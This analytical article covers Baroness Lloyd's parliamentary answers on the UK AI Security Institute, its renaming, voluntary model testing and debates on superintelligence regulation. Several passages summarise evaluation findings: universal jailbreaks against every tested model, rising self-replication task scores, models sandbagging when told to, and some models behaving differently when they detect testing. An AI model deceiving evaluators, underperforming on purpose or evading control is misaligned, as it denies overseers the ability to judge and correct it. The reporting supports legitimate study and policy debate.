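# Baroness Lloyd of Effra on the AI Security Institute and frontier AI risk

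## The AI Security Institute, its change of name, and Baroness Lloyd's post

Baroness Lloyd of Effra is a Labour member of the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the UK Parliament, and has been a government minister since September 2025. Until July 2026 she served in the department responsible for artificial intelligence, and peers repeatedly asked her about the AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI is a government body that tests the most advanced AI models, often before their release, and studies the dangers they might pose, including help with biological weapons and loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. It can advise but cannot give orders, and companies let it examine their models voluntarily.

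### A research body without legal powers

The Institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced in April 2023. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In November 2023, during the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the government turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the government's founding policy paper, gave it the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The Institute would evaluate models, do its own research, and pass information between companies, governments and outside researchers.

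The paper listed four areas for the first evaluations. Testers would examine abilities that could help people do harm through cybercrime, chemistry, biology or disinformation, and effects on society, including biased outputs and systemic discrimination. They would also measure how well a model's own safeguards held up, and look for signs of possible loss of control, such as an ability to deceive operators, copy itself or adapt when people tried to intervene.

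The paper also said that the Institute was "not a regulator". It would not certify any system as safe or take responsibility for a company's decision to release one. Its access to models depended on companies' goodwill. The leading companies had pledged to give the taskforce priority access, but the government said only that it would "seek" the same for the Institute.

A company gives the Institute access to a model before launch. Staff test it for dangerous abilities and try to break its safeguards, and the company then decides what to do about the findings. Hersey (2024) reported in *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* that the Institute had tested 16 models in the past year, and that by its own account companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had come forward because it was "world leading". The Institute says it has a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100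 technical staff. In *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, it describes its work with two of the largest developers as "voluntary collaborations".

In a 2026 article for CEPA, a think tank on European policy, Marta Granados Hernández wrote that the Institute found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that could have let users develop biological weapons, and that these were fixed before OpenAI released the model. The article is favourable to the Institute but concedes that it "lacks the power to impose decisions on governments or companies". The Institute could not have compelled OpenAI to share the model if the company had declined.

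### Labour's promise of binding rules

Labour won the July 2024 election with a manifesto that promised, as Computer Weekly quoted it, "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In the King's Speech that month, in which the monarch reads out the government's plans for new laws, ministers committed only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on the developers of such models. Bird & Bird's *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech* pointed out that neither the speech nor its briefing notes described those requirements. One clue to what they might be was that Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary after the election, had said in February 2024 that Labour would bring in a statutory code requiring AI companies to share testing data.

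In January 2025 the government also committed to putting the Institute on a statutory footing, which means that an Act of Parliament would set its existence and powers and no minister could remove them by decision alone. A&O Shearman's *UK Government response to report on governance of Artificial Intelligence* shows that this commitment differed from the manifesto promise of binding rules on companies. The government wanted the statute to strengthen the Institute's role in leading voluntary collaboration with developers, while compulsion would come from the binding rules. A statutory Institute might therefore still have needed developers' agreement to get access to their models.

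Neither measure had reached Parliament by the spring of 2026. In January 2025 ministers promised the consultation "shortly", but by March they were promising it "in due course", according to a House of Lords Library briefing. By December Liz Kendall, Kyle's successor, was considering "specific areas where we may need to act" rather than one large bill. The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 announced 37 bills. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* found no plan among them to regulate AI further, though one bill would let firms test innovative AI products under temporarily relaxed rules.

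The Institute has no statutory basis, so the government of the day decides its name, location and remit. Sunak's ministers set it up, and Kyle renamed it in a speech. In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, moved it to the Cabinet Office in a reorganisation of departments, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. None of these steps needed a vote in Parliament.

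### From "Safety" to "Security"

Kyle announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* ties the change to economic growth. Kyle argued that businesses will use AI only if they can trust it, so the country cannot have the benefits without dealing with the risks. He also argued that the new name matched what most people would expect such a body to do. He said its staff were scientists, not politicians, and were studying whether AI could help people make chemical and biological weapons or mount cyber-attacks, and how it "could undermine human control". He said they were not looking into freedom of speech or deciding what counted as bias.

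He supported this with the Institute's results. In 2024 models had for the first time performed at PhD level on sets of chemistry and biology questions, and every model the Institute tested was vulnerable to attempts to get round its safeguards. He said that losing control of advanced systems "would be catastrophic", and singled out artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that would match human ability across most intellectual tasks. He also reassured the industry that testing was "not a barrier to market access".

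Some things did change that day. Kyle launched a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, and its first subjects included AI-made images of child sexual abuse. He told the Institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, "open or closed" (whether or not their developers let others download them). The Institute would also work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre. But the accompanying press release, the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, quotes Kyle as saying that the Institute's work "won't change". Ian Hogarth, the Institute's chair, added that its focus had been on security from the start.

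Ten days later Kyle (2025) gave Parliament his reasons in *AI Security Institute*, a written statement that the government repeated in the Lords. He said that the name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". In a letter the same day to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, Kyle (2025) gave much the same account and explained where the excluded subjects would go. A scheme called the Fairness Innovation Challenge would deal with bias and discrimination, alongside the department's work on AI assurance, which concerns safe and responsible adoption.

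The Munich speech includes loss of human control among the subjects that the Institute's scientists study. The later statement and letter give weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as their examples, and mention possible risks "from the models themselves" only towards the end, citing the International AI Safety Report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Unlike the speech, they do not use the word "catastrophic" or mention AGI.

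The claim of continuity is accurate for most of the work, but "always" overstates it. One of the four areas in the 2023 paper included biased outputs and discrimination, and after February 2025 the government said that the Institute would not focus on bias. The team may never have spent much time on it. Critics noticed the omission at once, and LBC's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported the fear that ministers were "pivoting away from 'safety'". Research on loss of control continued under the new name. The Institute's list of research areas includes control, autonomy and alignment (making an AI system pursue the aims and respect the limits that people intend).

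Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, objected to the new name. In a debate on 8 January 2026, which Parallel Parliament (2026) reproduces from Hansard, the official record, he said that the government had "inexplicably" renamed the Institute, "muddling two distinct concepts". He did not define the two concepts, but he then asked for a broader idea of safety that would include financial, societal, reputational and mental health risks.

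The definitions in the 2023 paper support his point. There the UK government defined AI safety as understanding, preventing and mitigating harms from AI, deliberate or accidental, to anyone from an individual to the whole world. It defined AI security as protecting AI systems themselves from attack, such as theft or sabotage. Kyle used "security" in a third sense, to mean the security of the country and its citizens against what AI might do or help others to do. In defence of the new name, a model that helps someone make a pathogen is a problem in all three senses, and the tests for it are the same. Loss of control fits the new name less easily, because it may involve no enemy or crime, only a system that behaves as nobody intended. "Safety" covers that case more naturally. Lord Leong, who replied for the government, did not address the point.

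### A minister without the AI brief

Baroness Lloyd was not yet a minister when the institute was renamed. She joined the government on 11 September 2025, and The Gazette records that the King made her a life peer by Letters Patent dated 13 October, eight months after the Munich speech. She was deputy chief of staff to Prime Minister Tony Blair from 2005 to 2007, according to the encyclopaedia entry *Liz Lloyd, Baroness Lloyd of Effra*.

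UK Parliament's *Parliamentary career* page lists three posts that she began with and held at once. She was a junior minister in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, a junior minister in the Department for Business and Trade, and a government whip. Her title in the science department was Minister for Digital Economy. The UK government's *Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State (Minister for Digital Economy)* page does not include AI among her responsibilities, which it lists as cyber, telecoms, space, economic security, the Regulatory Innovation Office, digital inclusion and skills, and entrepreneurial talent.

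Kanishka Narayan, Minister for AI and Online Safety, held the AI brief and was responsible for the Institute, as Akin Gump's *First Cabinet-Level UK AI Minister* (2026) notes. Narayan sits in the House of Commons, so he could not answer questions in the Lords. The department needed someone there to speak on all its work, and until she moved to other departments in July 2026, that was often Baroness Lloyd.

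### What a ministerial answer is worth

Peers have three main ways to get an answer. An oral question takes a few minutes in the chamber. The minister gives a prepared reply, and peers then ask follow-up questions without notice, which officials can only anticipate. For a written question, officials normally draft the answer and the minister approves it. One about the Institute, dated 14 October 2025, the day after Baroness Lloyd became a peer, was answered on 28 October. A question for short debate gives more peers a chance to speak and ends without a vote. In the debate of 8 January 2026, Lord Fairfax of Cameron opened, eleven others spoke for roughly three minutes each, and the minister had 13 minutes to reply.

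In each case the minister speaks for the government. Under collective responsibility, ministers defend its policy in public whatever they may think in private, so their answers are good evidence of the official position but weak evidence of their own views. Written answers are the weakest evidence of those views. Baroness Lloyd's replies of 7 November 2025, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and of 17 December share most of their sentences, including one about "considerable debate and uncertainty" over AGI and superintelligence (AI that would far exceed human ability in nearly every intellectual task). Lord Leong also opened an oral answer on 3 February 2026 with "considerable debate", so the phrase evidently comes from the department.

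Ministers sometimes distinguish their own opinions from the Government's. On 8 January Lord Leong promised to set out "the Government's position", and later prefaced his doubts about a single AI bill with "Personally, I think". Those words are his, not Baroness Lloyd's. He also answered the oral question of 22 January. That answer is easy to misattribute because the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) leaves out the speakers' names.

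Baroness Lloyd appears never to have explained or defended the Institute's change of name in Parliament. She came closest on 26 March 2026, during an oral question about the AI growth lab, a planned scheme for testing AI products under temporarily modified rules. Earl Russell, a Liberal Democrat, said that the government had "conspicuously rebranded" the Institute while shifting its language from safety to growth. He asked whether safety rules would be beyond the lab's reach, and why ministers were so reluctant to bring forward safety duties in an AI bill. She replied that the lab would have "robust safeguards to protect fundamental rights and safety", but did not address the name or the bill. The full exchange in Westminster Brief shows that she did not return to the name later. Ministers can choose which points in a question to answer, so her silence does not show what she thinks of the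 change.

Her written answers keep Kyle's framing. His letter refers to "serious AI risks with security implications", and her answer of 7 November to "emerging AI risks with serious security implications", but her examples vary. On 28 October, in Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), she named cyber risks, chemical and biological risks, criminal misuse and "risks from autonomous systems". The answer of 7 November leaves out cyber-attacks, gives fraud as its example of crime and refers to "loss of control". The answer of 17 December lists only chemical and biological weapons and loss of control. Each list begins with "including", so an item missing from one may still be in the Institute's remit. But autonomous systems or loss of control appear in all three lists alongside chemical and biological threats, whereas Kyle's letter left risks from the models themselves to a separate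 paragraph about the future.

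## October to December 2025: what the Institute is for and why it has no regulatory powers

Between October and December 2025, Baroness Lloyd answered four written questions about the Institute's powers and about superintelligence. None of her replies fully answered the question. Parallel Parliament reproduces all four exchanges, and comparing them shows that much of the wording came from stock text.

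### Four written answers

A peer asked whether the government planned to expand the Institute's advisory role "to include binding regulatory functions". On 28 October Baroness Lloyd replied that the Institute was committed to scientific research into the most serious emerging risks, from cyber risks to autonomous systems (AI that acts over many steps without a person directing each one). She said existing regulators should regulate "most AI systems" at the point of use, and that data protection, competition, equality and sector rules already applied. Her answer implies that the government did not plan to give the Institute binding powers, because she described its role as research and left regulation to other bodies, but she did not say so explicitly. She also did not say who should regulate the remaining AI systems.

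The department had answered much the same question differently seven months earlier. Feryal Clark, then the AI minister, told an MP on 31 March 2025 that the government was "clear in its ambition to bring forward legislation" on the most powerful systems. Baroness Lloyd inherited the position Clark took in July. Asked then about statutory powers for the Institute, Clark did not mention legislation and said that most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use.

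Baroness Eaton, a Conservative, asked whether the government had carried out a risk assessment of what superintelligent AI could do to national security. Baroness Lloyd replied on 7 November that the possibility of AGI and superintelligence "must be taken seriously", and that the Institute's role was to build "an evidence base" so that the government could understand the security implications. She said it worked with experts and companies to assess the risks. She described continuing research but did not say whether anyone had completed an assessment. Such a document might well be secret, but she did not say that either.

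On 12 November, Baroness Lloyd answered a question about what powers ministers were considering, as they prepared legislation, for superintelligent AI that threatened national security. She named none. She listed the same existing rules as before and said that the government "remains committed to taking further steps where required". She did not say what would make further steps necessary, or explain how data protection, competition or equality law would help against a system that threatened the country.

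In December Lord Robathan, another Conservative, asked what assessment the government had made of the risks of superintelligent AI. The reply of 17 December was a shortened version of the one Baroness Eaton had received. A day later, the Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave far more specific evidence. It said it was "plausible" that progress would lead to AGI in the coming years, and described a worst case of "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control". The Institute had tested models on simplified versions of the tasks a system would need to complete to copy itself across the internet. The best success rate rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% by summer 2025. The Institute thought models were unlikely to copy themselves in real conditions, and had no evidence of any trying to do so unprompted.

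Baroness Lloyd may not have mentioned the report's findings because departments seldom reveal findings before publication. The report would not have settled Lord Robathan's question anyway. Ministers stressed in the UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, that the report was neither a prediction nor an assessment of real-world risks.

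The following statements recur in the four answers, some of them word for word.

| Statement | 28 Oct | 7 Nov | 12 Nov | 17 Dec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is "considerable debate and uncertainty" about AGI and superintelligence, but the possibility is serious | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI may worsen existing risks and create new ones | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| The Institute's role is to build an evidence base | No | Yes | No | Yes |
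| The most advanced systems pose "distinct opportunities and risks" | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Data protection, competition, equality and sector rules already apply | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| The government will ensure that the UK is prepared for the changes AI will bring | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Officials seem to have had one text about regulation and another about superintelligence, and the answer of 12 November, to a question about both, draws on both. Some of the same wording also went to the Commons. When an MP asked for an assessment of how mandatory pre-deployment testing would affect the risk to the public, Kanishka Narayan's reply of 28 October gave no assessment and ended with the sentence about being prepared for change. With so much of the wording agreed in advance, peers did not get more detail by asking more precise questions.

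### The exchange of 17 November

In the chamber, Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative, pressed Baroness Lloyd on when the government would publish its consultation on AI legislation and introduce a bill. She said she could not confirm the timing, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025). Lord Holmes complained that this government, like the last one, had chosen to "wait and see". He cited a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent body that studies how AI and data affect people, in which 72% said specific regulation would make them more comfortable with AI. She replied that AI "is already regulated in the UK".

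Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, a Labour peer, then raised the misuse of AI by "pernicious actors". She wanted reassurance that the government was regularly stress-testing these threats and preparing answers to them, so that the country would not have "any catastrophic incidents". She also asked whether the lessons would inform future legislation.

Baroness Lloyd said that the government had set up the Institute to provide "exactly this kind of evidence". It had tested more than 30 frontier models, including those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It also worked with the National Cyber Security Centre and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, so that its findings would inform preparations for AI-related incidents.

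Baroness Lloyd did not promise that there would be no catastrophe, and no minister could honestly have done so. But she answered a question about stress-testing threats by describing tests of models. Testing a model shows what it can do, while stress-testing a threat shows whether the authorities could cope if someone used the model to cause harm. The Institute had done some stress-testing too. Its director, Beaumont (2025), wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that it had run exercises with national security partners to help officials plan for new AI abilities and coordinate faster in a crisis. Mentioning those exercises would have answered the question more closely. On legislation, Baroness Lloyd said only that the Institute's research would "continue to inform our approach".

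Later in the exchange Viscount Colville of Culross, an independent crossbench peer, asked whether the government would take AI-generated disinformation as seriously as cyber-attacks. Baroness Lloyd responded by talking about media literacy and the school curriculum. Disinformation had been among the Institute's first subjects in 2023, and in 2025 the Institute published a study of AI persuasion with more than 76,000 participants, according to Beaumont. She did not mention that work, and none of her lists of the Institute's priorities includes disinformation.

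### What "more than 30 models" means

The figure matches the Institute's own. Narayan had used it three weeks earlier, and the Institute repeated it in December in the Trends Report and in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. Outsiders cannot easily check it, because the Trends Report gives overall trends and does not compare named models or developers. The total covers two years of work and includes tests before and after release, so it does not mean the Institute examined 30 models before the public could use them.

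AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written in its first year, describes three levels of testing. At the first level, a model answers questions on topics such as laboratory techniques, and a second language model marks the answers against criteria written by human experts. The model also attempts practical tasks, such as "capture the flag" exercises, in which testers give it software tools and it must find text hidden in a target computer system. This requires some of the skills of a real attacker. The Institute compares the scores with those of people or earlier models. The tests take a few days, or one to two weeks including checking and reporting.

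If the results are worrying, staff spend another week or two on a second level of testing, drawing out abilities that the automatic tests may have missed and devising new attacks. The third level can take several weeks. Specialists question the model at length, and the Institute may run an "uplift" study, which compares people using the model with people who have only existing tools such as internet search. In one comparison that the Institute reported in December 2025, non-experts using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing workable laboratory instructions for recovering a virus.

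Testers also attack the safeguards meant to stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. They look for a "universal jailbreak", a technique that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of request. By December 2025 they had found one for every system they had tested. But defences against biological misuse had improved. The expert time needed to defeat them rose from ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart.

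The number of models tested therefore counts examinations, which models neither pass nor fail. The Institute said it did not issue certificates because the science was too young, and techUK (2024), the technology industry's trade body, described the tests as "early warning signs". Time also limits the testing. According to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the Institute received Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025, seven days before its launch. The Institute estimates that a week is enough for the automatic tests but not for the most thorough ones. Baroness Lloyd's figure shows that the government had a serious testing programme, but not that the models were safe or that the country was ready for an incident.

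### The case for regulating AI where people use it

In January 2026, Baroness Lloyd gave her clearest reason for regulating the "vast majority" of AI at the point of use, which was that AI is "a general-purpose technology with a wide range of applications" (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). The same model might summarise a patient's notes, sort job applications and write advertisements, and the dangers differ in each case. A health regulator will understand the dangers of summarising patients' notes better than a single AI regulator would. On 17 November 2025, she had also said that existing regulators could take account of rapid developments and tailor their approach.

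Lord Ranger of Northwood, a Conservative, said that the European Union's AI Act had burdened small firms and deterred investment, and he praised Britain's more flexible approach. Baroness Lloyd called this "an extremely good point" and said that Britain's approach was designed to safeguard security, build trust and bring economic benefits.

For most everyday uses this is a reasonable position, provided that a competent regulator exists. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute doubted that one always does. On 29 October, the day after Baroness Lloyd's first written answer, he told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that Britain regulates AI "only incidentally and not well" (*Human rights and the regulation of AI*, 2025, uncorrected transcript). He said that no regulator covered recruitment or large parts of the benefits and tax systems, and that existing regulators lacked money and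 powers. Sarah Kiden, a researcher at the University of Southampton, told the same session that regulators would need new skills.

Birtwistle also objected that "very few rules" applied to the development of AI, and that those were confined to safety fields such as medicine. Computer Weekly quotes a similar admission by the previous, Conservative government, which warned in February 2024 that existing laws and regulators' remits "may not effectively mitigate the risks" of highly capable general-purpose systems.

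This gap matters most for the risks on Baroness Lloyd's list. If someone uses a model to design a pathogen, that use is a crime, and no sector regulator is supervising it. The developer is better placed to prevent it by building safeguards into the model. AISI found that the strength of safeguards depended mainly on how much effort developers put into them, and that more capable models were not reliably better protected. If a developer lets anyone download a model, it cannot later fix the copies, so a rule that applies only when someone uses the model may come too late. Such a rule may also miss loss of control, which might not involve a user.

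In her written answer of 24 November on testing and suicide prevention, as recorded by Parallel Parliament, Baroness Lloyd cited the government's partnerships with developers and the Institute's tests, which she said led to "tangible changes to AI models before deployment". This work before release relies on cooperation. Legal duties begin after release, and for that period she cited the Online Safety Act 2023, which requires many online services to protect users from illegal suicide and self-harm content. The Act places duties on services, including those that offer chatbots.

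The government's answer to the gap is the Institute itself. In evidence from February 2026, published by the UK Parliament, Narayan said that the Institute "complements the regulatory regimes we have" with a deeper understanding of models before deployment, and that it shared what it knew with Ofcom, the communications regulator. There is good evidence that cooperation produces results. Beaumont reported that work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological misuse had revealed dozens of weaknesses, and the Institute said that both companies had given it non-public tools and details of their safeguards. Companies might share less with a body that could punish them, which would be a reasonable argument for giving the Institute no regulatory powers. Baroness Lloyd did not make that argument in these answers, and Parliament could still give a different body powers to act on the Institute's findings.

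In her answers, Lloyd made a fair case for regulating most AI where people use it. She did not explain why the few most powerful models, which Labour had promised in its manifesto to regulate, should be free of binding rules during development. She referred to "most" and "the vast majority", which allows for exceptions, but by the end of 2025 she had not said what rules, if any, should apply to those exceptions.

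## January to March 2026: superintelligence, loss of control and work with other countries

Peers questioned Baroness Lloyd about superintelligence twice in the last week of January 2026, and her replies contain her fullest statements on loss of control. The peers relied on two official warnings, from the Institute and from MI5, the domestic security service.

### Two official warnings

Sir Ken McCallum, MI5's director-general, gave his annual threat update on 16 October 2025. The House of Lords Library records that he raised the possibility of a new kind of threat from AI systems that act on their own and "may evade human oversight and control". He described himself as broadly a tech optimist and said he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios". He said AI might never mean people harm, but that ignoring its potential to cause harm would be reckless. He named the Institute among the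 bodies that should already be thinking about how to defend the country.

The Library's briefing describes two routes to loss of control. In the passive route, people stop supervising a system properly because its decisions are too fast or opaque, they trust it too much, or competition pushes them to automate more than they can oversee. In the active route, the system undermines human control because someone designed it to or because its goals conflict with what people intend.

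The Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of 18 December 2025 covered abilities that a system would need for the active route, including self-replication. The best success rate on self-replication tasks had risen from under 5% to over 60%. AISI based those figures on 11 of its 20 tasks, which include passing identity checks for financial services and buying computing power from a cloud provider. Models were best at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and keep access to those machines. A real escape would require completing every stage in sequence without anyone noticing, so a 60% score on simplified tasks does not mean a 60% chance of escape.

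The other ability is "sandbagging", or deliberately doing badly in a test. A model that could hide a dangerous ability would make AISI's other tests less reliable. AISI found that some models could sandbag when told to. It tried to catch them by checking their answers and written reasoning, and by looking for signs of deception in their internal activity. Both methods were less accurate on a larger model doing a complex task. AISI also searched more than 2,700 records of past tests and found no case of a model reasoning, unprompted, about underperforming, though a few models detected that they were being tested and behaved differently. It acknowledged that the search could have missed some cases.

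AISI concluded from this evidence that some of the abilities needed to evade control were improving. It said the severity of its worst case, "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control", justified close attention, though it did not predict that outcome. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly describes loss of control as a risk whose likelihood is uncertain, whose severity could be extreme, and which might need substantial preparation. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) argues that weak evidence from current systems does not disprove the theory of loss of control, because the danger may appear only in more capable systems.

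The MI5 warning prompted Lord Fairfax's debate on 8 January, to which Lord Leong replied. Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026) records Lord Clement-Jones asking him whether regulating AI by its use gives "a free pass" to the developers of general models. Lord Leong answered that the government was still trying to find out what level to regulate at. Baroness Lloyd faced much the same question later that month.

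### The oral question of 26 January

Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, asked what plans the government had to regulate the development of superintelligent AI. Baroness Lloyd replied that people were still debating the definition of superintelligence and "whether it is achievable", according to Parallel Parliament. She said that the Institute helped the government to identify emerging risks, including "pathways towards any kind of superintelligence", and that its findings would inform existing regulators. She set out no plan to regulate development. The start of her reply was more sceptical than her written answers of the previous autumn, in which she had said that the possibility of superintelligence must be taken seriously.

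Lord Hunt then quoted MI5 and the Institute's worst case. He said that companies developing superintelligence did not know what the outcome would be and faced no barriers, and he urged the government to start talking to other countries about safety controls. Baroness Lloyd said that ministers took the Institute's advice "very seriously", repeated the case for regulating most AI at the point of use, and agreed that collaboration with other countries was critical. She did not say whether the government would propose any controls to those countries.

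Lord Clement-Jones asked how the government could credibly claim to take superintelligence seriously when it had not even published a consultation 18 months after the election. Baroness Lloyd pointed to data protection guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office and to the medicines regulator's trial scheme for AI medical devices, neither of which deals with superintelligence. She promised to keep peers informed "should and when" the government brought forward a consultation, which left open whether there would be one. Ministers had promised one "shortly" a year earlier.

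Baroness Harding of Winscombe, a Conservative, worried that the Institute was studying only what AI does and not what it should do. She asked for a commission on superintelligence similar to the philosopher Mary Warnock's inquiry into the ethics of human embryology, which the government commissioned in 1982. Lord Hunt explained the precedent's appeal three days later. Warnock proposed a 14-day limit on experiments with human embryos when scientists could keep them alive for only two days, so Parliament had a moral rule to consider before the technology made it urgent. Lord Hunt said that the resulting framework had helped British research to compete.

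Baroness Lloyd replied that the Institute examined the science and implications of AI, worked with other research bodies on the effects on society and the economy, and published its findings. She said this approach was "bearing great fruit". She neither accepted nor rejected a commission. She also did not address the point on which the request depended, which is that tests can show what a system can do but not whether anyone should build it. The analogy with embryo research has limits, because Parliament could regulate British embryo laboratories directly, whereas much of the work on superintelligence takes place abroad. A commission's rules might therefore have limited reach, but she did not raise this objection.

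The crossbencher Lord St John of Bletso asked which economic and labour market risks were specific to superintelligence. Baroness Lloyd replied, without mentioning jobs, that AI capabilities had risen sharply over 18 months and that further growth was "almost certain". In her clearest statement on loss of control that day, she said the Institute was tracking abilities that "would test the limits of human control", which she called one of the most pertinent questions for anyone thinking about superintelligence.

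Viscount Camrose, a Conservative, said that regulation would have to be global and asked whether Britain was making full use of its power to bring countries together. Baroness Lloyd cited trade deals, relationships with other governments and an international network of testing bodies. Lord Browne of Ladyton, from Labour, asked her to assure the House that existing regulatory structures were adequate. She did not give that assurance, but agreed that regulators needed the capacity and expertise to deal with a fast-moving technology and said the government was helping them to get it.

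### Lord Hunt's call for a moratorium

On 29 January Lord Hunt opened a short debate on whether the government would propose an international moratorium on developing superintelligent AI. He thanked ControlAI, a campaign group that wants a ban, for its support. He argued that each company feels compelled to go faster because its competitors are, and that no country has an interest in losing control of its military systems (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He answered the objection that it was the wrong time for a treaty by pointing to nuclear arms reduction during the Cold War and to the Chemical Weapons Convention. He also cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined it.

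Ten peers spoke before the minister, and half wanted a moratorium or a prohibition. Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, called it "our only hope", but expected it to be hard to agree and harder to enforce. The Bishop of Hereford wanted development to stop until people could build wisdom and love into machines and shut them down safely. The Church Times' *Peers debate merits and dangers of super AI* (2026) gave his argument particular attention. Baroness Foster of Aghadrumsee, a non-affiliated peer, asked the government to treat the risk of extinction as a national security priority. Lord Clement-Jones supported a prohibition until there was broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. He argued that regulating superintelligence at the point of use must fail, because no regulator could control the uses of something more intelligent than itself.

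The other five doubted that a moratorium would work or did not want one. Lord Tarassenko, a crossbencher, had spoken to colleagues at the Institute and at the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for data science and AI, and said his own conclusion was that a moratorium would be unenforceable. He supported Baroness Harding's commission and asked for a consultation on general-purpose AI, which would consider whether to put the Institute on a statutory footing and compel companies to open their models for testing.

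Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, thought a moratorium highly desirable but impossible while Donald Trump was US president. She wanted to require researchers to tell the government what they were doing. Lord Patel, a crossbencher, preferred measured regulation alongside other countries. Lord Stevenson of Balmacara, from Labour, opposed suppressing the research and doubted that Ofcom, which already had enough to do, could take on superintelligence. Lord Markham, a Conservative, feared that North Korea or al-Qaeda would develop superintelligence first if only the West stopped.

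Lord Markham's objection applies to a one-sided halt, which Lord Hunt had not proposed. Lord Markham's other point, that a rogue state could hide AI work more easily than a nuclear programme, is harder to answer. AISI's report gives it some support, because the cost of building a system with any given level of ability has historically fallen fast, so a ban would have to cover more and more possible developers over time. Lord Tarassenko's proposal for compulsory testing avoids much of this difficulty, because Parliament could impose testing on companies doing business in Britain without waiting for a treaty.

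### Her reply of 29 January

Baroness Lloyd did not use the words "moratorium" or "superintelligence" in her speech. Hersey (2026), in *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*, reported the speech as a dismissal of Lord Hunt's call. That is a fair reading, but Baroness Lloyd never said that the government opposed a moratorium or explained why it might.

Baroness Lloyd said the government had to make sure that AI "remains secure and controllable". She did not say how it would judge whether a system met that standard, or what it would do about one that failed. In a sentence taken almost word for word from the Trends Report, she said that one of the Institute's priorities was tracking abilities that would help AI to evade human control. An MP asked what mechanisms coordinated the government's preparations for loss of control. In his answer on 5 March,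 also in Parallel Parliament, Kanishka Narayan used another of the report's phrases, saying that "many experts" took the possibility seriously.

Her most concrete example was the Alignment Project, a fund the Institute set up with other backers, which she said was distributing £15 million for research. Three weeks later the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* put the total at more than £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, for some 60 projects in eight countries. Other backers include Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and public bodies in Canada and Australia. The project offers researchers across disciplines up to £1 million in funding, as well as computing power and advice from the Institute's scientists.

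The project addresses the right problem, because better alignment would make loss of control less likely. Its funding is small beside the £500 million or more that she cited in the same speech for the Sovereign AI Unit, which invests in British AI companies, although this comparison leaves out the part of the Institute's own £66 million annual budget that it spends on loss of control. Research grants also cannot oblige developers to use the findings.

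She said the Institute shared evidence on the most serious risks with the Home Office, the National Cyber Security Centre and other security organisations, "to ensure that the Government act on these insights". She did not identify anyone with the power to stop a company from developing or releasing a dangerous model. She said the government was "prepared to step up" and take further action, but that she could not speculate on legislation before it was announced to Parliament. She praised the precision of Lord Tarassenko's definitions but did not answer his requests for a consultation date, compulsory testing or an ethics commission.

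Lord Tarassenko tried again on 3 February, asking for an expert working group on the rapid progress towards superintelligence. Lord Leong replied for the government without saying yes or no, according to Parallel Parliament. He said that the Institute tested models against "clear red lines", including self-replication and deception, and had carried out more than 30 such tests in "the last couple of months", but the Institute's own figure covered two years. Baroness Lloyd had used the figure correctly five days earlier, and she did not claim that there were red lines.

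### Competitiveness as a form of safety

Baroness Lloyd ended by speaking about taking the risks of AI seriously and about Britain's ambition to lead in developing and deploying it. "This is the way that will keep us safest of all," she said. "This" may refer to both aims, but she went on to say that Britain's resilience depended on "our being competitive in an AI-enabled world", and that it mattered who built and influenced the models, data and infrastructure.

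There is a reasonable argument for this, since a country that depends entirely on foreign AI has little say over how it works and may lose access to it in a crisis. On 8 January Lord Leong had acknowledged that US companies were the main providers of frontier models, and said Britain wanted resilience and strategic advantage, "not total self-reliance". Agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere were meant to secure access and influence. Lord Markham's fear of hostile states supports the same argument, since countries that stop developing AI may be at the mercy of those that continue.

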